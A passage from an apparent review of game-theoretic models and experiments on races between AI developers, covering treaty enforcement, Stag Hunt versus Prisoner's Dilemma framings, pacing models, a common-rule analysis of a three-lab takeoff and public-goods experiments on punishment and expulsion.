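The Montreal Protocol requires members to discourage exports to outsiders of technology for making the banned chemicals, but it exempts technology for containing, destroying or replacing them. Because withholding safety research can backfire, as noted earlier, an AI agreement could likewise restrict outsiders' access to computing power but leave safety methods open to all. The protocol also lets members trade with a non-member that meets all its requirements and reports its data. A similar exemption would spare a developer from the restrictions if it works safely but refuses to sign, for instance because it distrusts the other members.

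Barrett cautions against extending the theory from countries to companies. Companies under the same courts can sign an enforceable contract if the law allows them to cooperate, and they cannot negotiate openly if it doesn't. The comparison with treaties therefore fits governments best, or developers whose governments would have to enforce an agreement between them.

Even then, the penalty for staying out is less reliable when there are only a few players. A country outside the Montreal Protocol soon faced restrictions from most of the world. If one of five frontier developers refuses to join, the treaty loses a fifth of the industry, and the outsider may have its own chips or a government willing to supply them. A small group doesn't make a treaty self-enforcing either, since only two countries cooperate in Barrett's example of five. Montreal's fund for poorer countries would also be hard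 to copy. It paid countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas an AI fund might have to compensate the leading developer for giving up its chance at the prize.

Members of a treaty can also cheat in secret. Barrett concludes that a treaty able to deter outsiders can deter cheats without further measures, because a cheat can harm the others no more than it would by leaving. This is true only if the others can see what it does. CFCs and refrigerators had to cross borders, where customs officers could stop them, but a developer can train a model and use it internally without selling anything. Until someone noticed, a cheat could keep its access to chips, cloud computing and shared research, which would leave it better placed to race than a developer openly outside the treaty.

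The penalty might also come too late. Montreal's ban on imports from outsiders began more than two years after the first countries signed, and its ban on exports to them more than five years after. Ozone depletion was slow enough for the treaty to work despite these delays. In the short AI race described earlier, a late penalty doesn't change who wins. A developer that already owned the chips for its next model could continue at full speed for some time after its suppliers cut it off.

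## Races in which one developer's disaster harms all

In Han and colleagues' race models, a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk, but several recent models assume that a disaster at one developer ends every developer's profits. Avoiding disaster is then a pure public good. A careless developer would still lose its own profits, though, and fear of this could restrain it without any agreement. The strength of that restraint depends on how much one developer's caution lowers the total risk and on what that developer gives up by being cautious.

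### Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt

People often describe the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Others call it a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. In a Stag Hunt, each side does best by matching its rival, whether that means racing or holding back. Preventing a race in a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore requires penalties or rewards that change each side's incentives, whereas in a Stag Hunt each side only needs to be confident that the other will hold back.

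*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows that the outcome can depend on whether risks add up. Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. A developer that starts gains 1 and the other gains nothing from it, but both suffer expected damage d. If both start, each suffers 2d if the damage adds up, or d if the second process adds no further danger.

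| | Both start | Starts alone | Holds back alone | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage adds up, d = 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Damage adds up, d = 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Damage does not add up, d = 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The first row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Starting raises a developer's payoff by 0.25 whatever the other does, yet each loses 0.5 if both start. In the second row, a developer that starts hurts itself more than it gains, so it doesn't start even if its rival does. The third row is a Stag Hunt. A developer whose rival has already started faces the full damage either way, so it gains by starting too, but neither has a reason to start first.

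Conitzer expects a second process to add some damage, but less than the first. If it adds half as much, the same payoffs give a Prisoner's Dilemma when d is between 0.67 and 1 and a Stag Hunt when d is between 1 and 2. When d is above 2, neither developer would start, whatever the other did.

Players in a Stag Hunt can end up in the bad outcome even when doing nothing is safe. Conitzer compares this to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. Both are used to lighting small candles, which have never done any harm, but one day the shops have only very large ones. Each tenant expects the other to carry on as usual, so each lights a large candle. AI developers may likewise expect one another to keep going because doing so was reasonable when the systems were weaker.

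In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find both games in a contest between two countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting risk. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both suffer expected damage c, which is no greater if both accelerate.

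Accelerating alone therefore brings an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same structure as a Stag Hunt. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. Each country then accelerates whatever the other does if c = 1, but neither wants to accelerate first if c = 3.

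A Prisoner's Dilemma is possible here, even though the damage is not additive, because the countries compete for a single prize. If both accelerate, neither is more likely to win than before, and both are worse off. In Conitzer's game, by contrast, both developers get the full benefit if both start.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, where AGI could arrive in any round. In the example with c = 1, suppose each country chooses one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent per round, baseline development needs to earn 0.11 more per round than acceleration to keep both countries at the baseline. If the chance is 50 per cent, it needs to earn 1 more. Ordinary commercial rewards for reliability could therefore restrain the countries while AGI is distant, but would have less effect as it came closer.

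The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that, with plausible numbers, the Stag Hunt describes the race better. It measures each outcome against one in which nobody builds superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Winning the race is worth W, losing it is worth −W, and losing control of the AI is worth −D to both sides. A side that builds alone gains on average if the probability of losing control is below W/(W + D). This limit is 10 per cent if losing control is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the limit, a side that trusted the other not to build would not build either.

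The limit does not depend on how bad defeat would be, which answers the common argument for racing that a rival's victory would be intolerable. Fear of defeat makes a side quicker to race if it suspects the other of racing, but gives it no reason to race against a side it knows has stopped. The ratio of D to W matters a great deal, and one reader objects that it may be small for decision-makers. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely.

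The RAND report and the essay both conclude that verification is essential, because in either game each side races if it believes the other is racing. The essay also suggests that, strictly speaking, a treaty in a Stag Hunt would need no enforcement. That holds only while both sides believe the risk is above the limit. A country that came to think it had solved the control problem would be back in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and its rival could not easily tell.

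### When the rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter anyone once a race is under way. A developer in Tan's model compares deploying AGI now with letting its rival deploy first. A catastrophe would harm it equally in either case, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. A larger catastrophe makes the result worse without changing the developers' behaviour, so it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss. Tan, like Kapelko, calls this range the suicide region.

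Tan offers this as an alternative to the RAND model, in which countries choose before the race begins. The two results are compatible because Tan describes a Stag Hunt from the position of a player who assumes its rival is racing. In the RAND example, a country whose rival has already accelerated gets 6 − c if it accelerates too and 4 − c if it does not, so c cancels out there as well.

The cancellation is exact only if one developer's restraint leaves the risk unchanged. In the earlier illustration, if one of five careless developers becomes careful, the total risk falls from 67 to 59 per cent. A developer with enough to lose would value that 8-point reduction more than its chance of the prize.

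Tan proposes holding the developer that deploys liable, and a rule that shares the prize. Both remedies can change behaviour because they affect the two developers unequally. With two developers, the liability must be at least twice the damage a catastrophe does to each. Tan concedes that no court could collect it after an existential disaster, but argues that the threat would still deter developers, since they cannot know in advance whether a failure would be survivable. But a company can lose no more than its assets, which would be worth far less than the required liability, so sharing the prize looks more practical.

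### Keeping pace with safety

A developer that can see its rival slow down has more options than one that makes a single irrevocable choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, from zero to a maximum. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate below the maximum speed.

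A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Its probability per unit of time, called the hazard, can grow with the distance between the frontier and the threshold. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because a model that is already too advanced stays dangerous until safety catches up.

The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means advancing together only as fast as the threshold rises. If one is ahead when pacing begins, it slows or waits while the other catches up. Suppose, for example, that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10 per cent. Suppose also that the threshold rises half as fast as the firms can develop, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above it.

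| Annual hazard above the threshold | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5 to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 5 per cent if both pace. Both firms therefore prefer racing together if the hazard is below 5 per cent. If it is between 5 and 10 per cent, they prefer pacing together, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too, as in a Stag Hunt.

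The upper limit comes from the case of a leader whose rival always races. By slowing to the threshold speed, the leader gives up 10 percentage points of profit growth but avoids the hazard for as long as it remains ahead. When the hazard is above 10 per cent, the leader does better by slowing. A firm level with its rival does not have this option, because the frontier advances even if it slows. High risk therefore restrains a clear leader more reliably than it restrains two level firms, which can still race each other at high risk in one version of the model.

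In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both firms pacing. Both pace until one stops, and then both race permanently. Members of a voluntary agreement made a similar threat in the earlier model of safety commitments, but the shared danger made it doubtful that they would carry it out. Here a firm would carry it out, because slowing down alone would lose it more in profit than it gained from the lower risk.

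Faster safety research, greater patience and a higher hazard all make pacing easier to sustain. The effect of hazard is the opposite of what Tan concluded, because these firms can respond to each other's restraint by holding back too. But if the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continuing danger.

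### Hidden progress

Restraint is harder to sustain when rivals see new capabilities only after a delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capabilities stay internal for a fixed period, and only deployed capabilities earn profits or create danger. A firm that races in secret keeps its lead even after its rival starts racing too.

The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. In the example above, if firms also discount future profits at 15 per cent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

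| Annual hazard | Longest delay compatible with pacing |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

At a hazard of 10 per cent or more, even a lead that the rival never responds to is not worth the danger, so each firm can keep to the threshold without monitoring the other. The delays in the middle rows are long only because profits in the example grow slowly. If every rate, including the hazard, were ten times as high, the limit in the second row would fall from about two years to 11 weeks. A frontier developer could plausibly keep a model internal for that long.

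Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the evaluation group METR, inside AI companies to track internal research. This shortens the delay without forcing a company to release anything. It would help only above the lower limit of 5 per cent, because below that both firms would rather race even if each could fully observe the other.

A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives a reason for caution about transparency. It studies firms that can stop developing but never restart. When risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If news of a stop travels slowly, a firm gains little by setting an example, and both may continue until disaster strikes. Faster news makes it worthwhile to stop first, but it also makes waiting for proof that the rival has stopped more attractive. When firms have only moderate trust in each other's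 good sense, a modest improvement in transparency can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, though a further improvement restores it.

### The price of a month's delay

Gan uses the three-lab model mentioned earlier, in which a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, to estimate how much more slowly the labs would go under a common rule than in a race. The model covers the takeoff period, from AI that automates the engineering of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research, and if there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds, and a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time.

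Delay reduces danger in this model because safety knowledge accumulates and makes every later system safer. It also adds danger because the labs spend longer with risky systems in use. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay. Hazard here means the total over the takeoff period, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small.

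The race settles at the speed where a lab has nothing to gain by going slightly faster. Suppose one of N labs speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. The danger comes from only one of the N labs, so the total hazard rises by V/N. The lab gains i, the monthly discount rate, because its rewards come sooner. It also gains κ(N − 1)w/N from better odds of winning, where κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds and w is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Setting the cost equal to the gain and multiplying by N gives

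V = Ni + κ(N − 1)w

A lab's hurdle is the reduction in hazard it requires before it accepts a month of delay. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, κ = 0.075 and w = 0.5. These values give a hurdle of 0.75 plus 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month.

A common rule delays all the labs together, so nobody's odds of winning change. The labs also count all the hazard they avoid, so the hurdle is only i, or 0.25 per cent. If the contest alone were removed, each lab would still ignore two thirds of the hazard it adds, and the hurdle would be 0.75 per cent. If instead each lab counted all the hazard it adds but still competed for the prize, the hurdle would be 2.75 per cent.

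| | Hurdle, per month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all its own danger | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule amounts to stopping capability research almost completely and waiting. Labs can still finish in under six years because the stock of computing power doubles every six months, so 0.06 per cent of it is eventually enough for a lot of research. It is easier to imagine a government imposing a rule that delays arrival by no more than a year. Under that limit, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

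Even a 75 per cent risk of shared ruin does not turn this race into a Stag Hunt. Suppose each lab must choose between the racing speed and the common-rule speed. Gan's payoff formula then gives the following results, in multiples of what a surviving lab would be worth without the prize:

| Other labs that race | Payoff from racing | Payoff from going slowly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 1.59 |
| One | 0.92 | 0.54 |
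| Both | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Each lab does better by racing in every row of the table, but all three would get 1.59 if they all went slowly and only 0.48 if they all raced, which makes this a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The labs in Gan's model set their speed once, so they cannot respond to each other's choices, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do when they hold back only if the others do. Gan accepts that strategies which respond to rivals could change the result. The labs might therefore be able to enforce a rule through their own threats, without the outside authority that the table suggests they need, provided each could see the others' progress in time.

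### Assumed and derived numbers

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs to the model. Gan takes both figures and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A third target from the same example is that the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 40 per cent under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause and uses it to set how fast safety knowledge accumulates. The discount rate, the size of the prize and the racing labs' 50 per cent research share are also assumptions.

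The model derives the 69 months, the 6 per cent and the value of a month at racing speed, 8.3 per cent. Gan then chooses κ so that labs would race at that speed. The contest's 7.5 per cent is what remains of the 8.3 after subtracting 0.75 for the other motives. Labs would need this strong additional motive to race so fast despite so much danger, but the figure does not measure how much they actually care about winning.

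The motive can be weaker if the danger is smaller. With a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at racing speed, the hurdle is 1.7 per cent a month and a common rule lowers the probability to 3.8 per cent. Removing only the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule, compared with 91 per cent in the main case. Removing it after making each lab count its own danger in full closes only a further 20 per cent of the gap, compared with 39 per cent in the main case. Below a probability of about 12 per cent, impatience and indifference to others' losses would make labs race faster than Gan assumes, even with no prize.

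A very fast takeoff also weakens the case for delay. If the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, each month with a dangerous system in use carries so much risk that labs gain less by prolonging the period. No value of κ then reproduces the assumed race. If κ is left unchanged, labs race at the highest speed available.

### More competitors

In Gan's main version, adding a lab raises the hurdle for every lab, because each is then responsible for a smaller share of the total danger and has one more rival to take the prize from.

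| Labs | Hurdle, per month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With four labs, the research share reaches the model's maximum of 95 per cent, with the other 5 per cent going to safety, so a fifth lab makes no difference. The table assumes that the number of labs does not change how dangerous the industry is at a given speed. If each new lab instead added a fixed amount of danger, labs would not necessarily speed up as their number grew, but the total risk would still rise in the cases Gan calculates.

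Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. Gan holds each lab's safety effort fixed and gives every new lab its own computing power, whereas their model has firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

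They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account of the work by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it dropped out, so it may as well try to win. Tan's developers and Conitzer's tenants reason the same way. This reasoning might also explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing heavily in the race, since a common limit would mean that none of them had to match the others.

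Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but it reduces risk when the number of competitors is below the critical size and increases risk above it. With few competitors, firms can use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed. A cap on computing power could therefore do harm in a concentrated industry even if it would help in a crowded one. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Having fewer firms would also make an agreement easier to monitor, though consolidation brings the usual harms of weaker competition and gives the remaining firms more power.

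### One developer's restraint

A developer that slows down alone might hope that its rivals will follow, and the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predicts that they will if the commitment is credible. Gan's model gives an idea of how far they would follow. The table shows its results when one of three racing labs limits its capability research and the other two adjust.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if the same limit bound all three | Share of the common rule's benefit |
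|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down from 50 per cent because the restrained lab has almost dropped out of the contest. Each of them now expects to win about half the time, so another month of lead is worth slightly less than before. With three labs, a small act of restraint slows the rivals only if the prize is worth more than three times what a surviving lab would have without it. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times as much.

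A fall from 75 to 57 per cent is a large benefit, but most of it goes to the restrained lab's rivals. By Gan's payoff formula, the lab's expected payoff falls by about a fifth, from 0.48 to 0.38, while each rival's more than doubles, to about 1. A company that cared about people outside the industry might well accept this loss, but one answerable to shareholders would find it hard to justify.

### Sharing discoveries instead of limiting speed

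Gan finds one other arrangement that, in ideal conditions, would lead labs to slow voluntarily to the pace a common rule would set. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so a lab would have to account for all the danger it added.

The usual approach to defectors is to form a club and keep its benefits from outsiders. If developers instead share everything they discover, one that races gains no lead over its rivals. But this arrangement is fragile, because a delay in publication restores part of the head start, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to race again. The model also leaves out that foreign developers would receive the findings. A lab that cheated would benefit from the others' discoveries while hiding its own, so enforcement would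 have to cover unpublished research, which is at least as hard to detect as a training run.

### Safety audits without a speed limit

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal safety controls and outside audits that does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from arriving earlier.

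Audits could still make labs take more care at a given speed. To see how much this might help, Gan raises the share of computing power every lab spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent.

| Share spent on safety | Racing labs' research share | Probability of catastrophe in the race | Under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

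In this model, labs that do five times as much safety research learn about safety only about 1.6 times as fast, because half of what they learn comes without any dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. They also use some of the added protection to go faster. At a safety share of 25 per cent, racing labs put the rest into capability research and leave nothing for customers.

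Labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, not only when there is more of it. A 25 per cent improvement in productivity would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept to their old speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. In the cases Gan calculates, the extra speed cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of such reductions in risk.

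These figures set a rough bound on what the accord could do by increasing safety effort, under assumptions that make the race extremely dangerous. They do not measure how well audits work. An auditor with the power to delay a training run until a lab fixed a problem would limit speed as well as check safety, so Gan's verdict would no longer apply. Turning the accord's current commitments into law would make them binding, but each lab would still choose its own pace.

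## Experiments with people and language models

The developers in these models either calculate their best move or copy whoever is doing well. People also get angry at free-riders, and many will pay to punish them. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, measured how this punishment affects cooperation. They put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Each token contributed to a shared project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so r was 1.6. The students played ten rounds in which they could fine one another and ten without fines.

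In the rounds with fines, members saw each other's contributions and could then assign penalty points. Each point cut the target's earnings from that round by a tenth. The punisher paid 1 token to give someone one point and 30 tokens to give someone ten.

If three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the defector earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. If the other three then spend one token each on punishment, the defector's earnings fall to 30.8, which is less than the 32 the defector would have earned by contributing. A purely selfish player would still not spend the token if the benefit went to other people in later rounds. But the students punished defectors even in sessions where the groups changed every round and they had almost no chance of meeting the same person again.

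| Average contribution out of 20 | No fines, all rounds | Fines, all rounds | No fines, last round | Fines, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that changed every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Groups that stayed together | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, students who contributed 14 to 20 fewer tokens than the others' average received an average of 6.8 penalty points. A penalty of that size would leave the defector in the example with about 14 tokens.

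These fines worked even though defectors received the same share of the project as everyone else, so fines can in principle protect a good whose restriction factor is 1. But the students could destroy about 13 tokens of a defector's earnings by spending 3. AI companies cannot reduce a rival's profits this way unless a government or a contract lets them.

Fines can also reduce players' earnings even when they raise contributions. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people, varying 14 features such as group size, the number of rounds and the price of a fine. In the first wave of experiments, allowing fines raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had. But average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if nobody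 contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody does.

In a second wave, the drop was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and narrowly missed statistical significance. These drops are averages, and the effect of fines varied widely between settings. Fines lowered earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The best predictor of the effect was whether players could talk to each other, though this interacted with other features, such as the length of the game.

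These figures exclude any benefit to people outside the group, which could make higher contributions worthwhile even when the contributors end up poorer.

### Expulsion

In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005) let groups expel defectors. They put 96 students into 16 groups of six. Each student received 10 tokens per round, and every token contributed to a shared project paid 0.6 tokens to each member. The groups played ten rounds with expulsion and ten without. After each round with expulsion, members could vote against one person, and three votes were enough to expel someone from a group of five or six. Expelled students still received 10 tokens per round but got nothing more from the project.

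If everyone else contributes fully, a student earns 36 tokens a round by contributing and 40 by defecting. An expelled student earns 10. A defector therefore gains 4 tokens once and, if the group expels them, loses 26 in every remaining round. The other five earn 30 each whether the defector stays or goes, so by expelling the defector they give up only the chance that the defector will reform.

The groups expelled 33 of the 96 students, 16 of them in the first two rounds. Those who remained contributed more than 80 per cent of their tokens after the first rounds. Counting expelled students as contributing nothing lowers the figure to about 70 per cent, still well above contributions in the ordinary game, which declined sharply. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues conclude that expulsion raised earnings overall, but the evidence is weaker when expelled students are included, and one test was significant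 only at the 7 per cent level. Contributions fell towards the end, when students had little left to lose from expulsion.

Of the main mechanisms tested in these experiments, only expulsion works by excluding defectors from the shared benefit. If expelled students had kept their share of the project, a defector would still have earned 40, the same as without the vote. An expelled AI developer would keep its protection from catastrophe, so it would lose only what the other members can withhold.

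Groups in the experiment were willing to expel people even though the remaining members gained nothing directly, and the threat of expulsion still raised contributions. This answers one doubt about restricting access to knowledge, that members might not exclude anyone because doing so leaves their own share unchanged.

### Deposits and agreements

Players in the experiments on fines could not decline to take part. *When does informal enforcement work?* describes an experiment in which players could free-ride either by staying out or by joining and then cheating, roughly as a country can stay out of a treaty or break it. Fines for cheats did not improve compliance when outsiders faced no enforcement, but they raised it significantly when players could also enforce participation. Players were also more willing to pay for punishment when they could punish both kinds of defector.

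This result poses a problem for the voluntary safety commitments described earlier, which do not punish those who openly stay out. It suggests that the scheme needs signatories to be ready to race against outsiders, because otherwise penalties for cheats might achieve very little.

Deposits can penalise cheats without a strong institution. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013), players decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough players joined, the members chose their contributions, and those who complied got their deposits back. If too few joined, everyone got their deposit back and played the ordinary game.

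The agreements came close to the best possible result when they required everyone to join, but were far less effective and sometimes disruptive when they required only some players to join. The earlier theory suggests this is because every player would like to be the outsider when the rule allows one.

Deposits don't exclude anyone either. Under the unanimity rule, one refusal stops the agreement for everybody, so the refuser loses its benefits too. The AVOID strategy in the evolutionary model discourages refusal in the same way, and it has the same weakness, because one determined refuser can block the agreement.

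In *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) found that deposits increased the public good even when they were smaller than the gain from cheating. This was also true when players were uncertain how much they would benefit from the public good. Cherry and McEvoy interpret the deposits as a coordination device. Perhaps paying one shows the other members that a player means to contribute, which matters to people who will contribute if they expect others to do so.

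McEvoy (2008) found that groups provided less of the public good when members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. Cheating was common, and an agreement needed more members to be stable. Groups provided significantly more when the agreement required everyone to join.

Outsiders can also help enforce an agreement. In *Paying to Punish on a free ride* (McEvoy, 2025), outsiders who contributed nothing were as likely as members to punish a member who broke the agreement. A company that never signed a safety pledge might likewise readily expose a rival that signed and cheated.

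### An AI race between two people

None of these games includes a race. In a study from July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han had people recruited online play a short version of the theoretical race described earlier. Each participant ran a company and competed against one other. In every round, both chose Safe, which moved their company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it by 1.5. They also earned points in each round:

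| | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round onwards, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end, by any margin, won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied received 50 points each.

A winner, or a player who tied, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60 per cent, someone who was Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk. Players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk.

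Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment. Most of the rest ran out of time or failed a test of their understanding of the rules. The main regressions use data from 338 participants.

### The value of one Unsafe round

Over nine rounds, two players who always play Safe each earn 9 points and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who always plays Unsafe against a rival who always plays Safe earns 21.6 points and the whole prize, but keeps them only if there is no setback. The table gives the expected payoffs.

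| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, a player does better by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the payoffs in the table form a Stag Hunt, so two players who start by choosing Safe would seem to have no reason to switch.

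Players can change their move from round to round. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round gives a player a half-step lead, which wins the entire prize. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, one Unsafe round in a nine-round race carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback. The average risk across all possible race lengths is higher, about 12 per cent, because one round is a larger share of a short race. Playing Unsafe once has an expected payoff of about 97, compared with 59 for always playing Safe, and leaves the rival with less than 9.

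A promise to stay Safe whatever others do therefore gives a rival reason to take one small risk, even if constant risk-taking would almost certainly ruin that rival. Any lead wins the whole prize, while risk increases only in proportion to the number of Unsafe rounds. A single Unsafe round would have to carry a risk of about 47 per cent to remove this incentive. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be skipping one safety test to release a model a few weeks earlier.

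Conditional restraint, in which a player starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move, does better. If the rival plays Unsafe in the first round and Safe afterwards, the player draws level in the second round and the race ends in a tie. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the rival then earns about 53 instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han compare four simple strategies and find that only this conditional one is stable at that level of risk. Always Safe is not stable at any of the three risk levels.

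Even this protection is incomplete, because the four strategies do not include waiting for the right moment to play Unsafe. A rival whose only Unsafe move comes in round five has a 20 per cent chance that the race ends before the conditional player can respond. This earns the rival about 61, slightly more than the 59 from staying Safe. As in the models with hidden progress, restraint weakens when one side may not have time to respond to the other.

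Under the experiment's rules, a player who takes risks but loses the race also avoids any setback. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who copies a rival that always chooses Unsafe stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 over nine rounds, while the winner can expect only 11.8. In reality, an AI developer that cut corners and finished second could still cause a disaster.

### How people played the race

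Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses: that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk would predict their moves. The data supported neither. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels. Attitudes to risk, measured by having each participant choose among six gambles ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, did not predict behaviour in the race.

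The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. In a simple comparison, this rate was significantly higher than in the other groups, but the difference was not significant in regressions that accounted for the pairing of players and their backgrounds. The groups also had quite different members, with about 69 per cent from South Africa in the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that risk influenced how people played.

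Fernández Domingos and Han also ran analyses they had not planned in advance. In these, a rival's Unsafe move was the strongest predictor of a player's Unsafe move in the next round. In one regression, it multiplied the odds of an Unsafe move by about 2.4, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 70. Players who opened with an Unsafe move also tended to remain less careful later.

Some of this pattern may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to race throughout. In another model, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the estimated effect of the rival's last move is much smaller and narrowly misses significance. People probably retaliated, but it is unclear how strongly.

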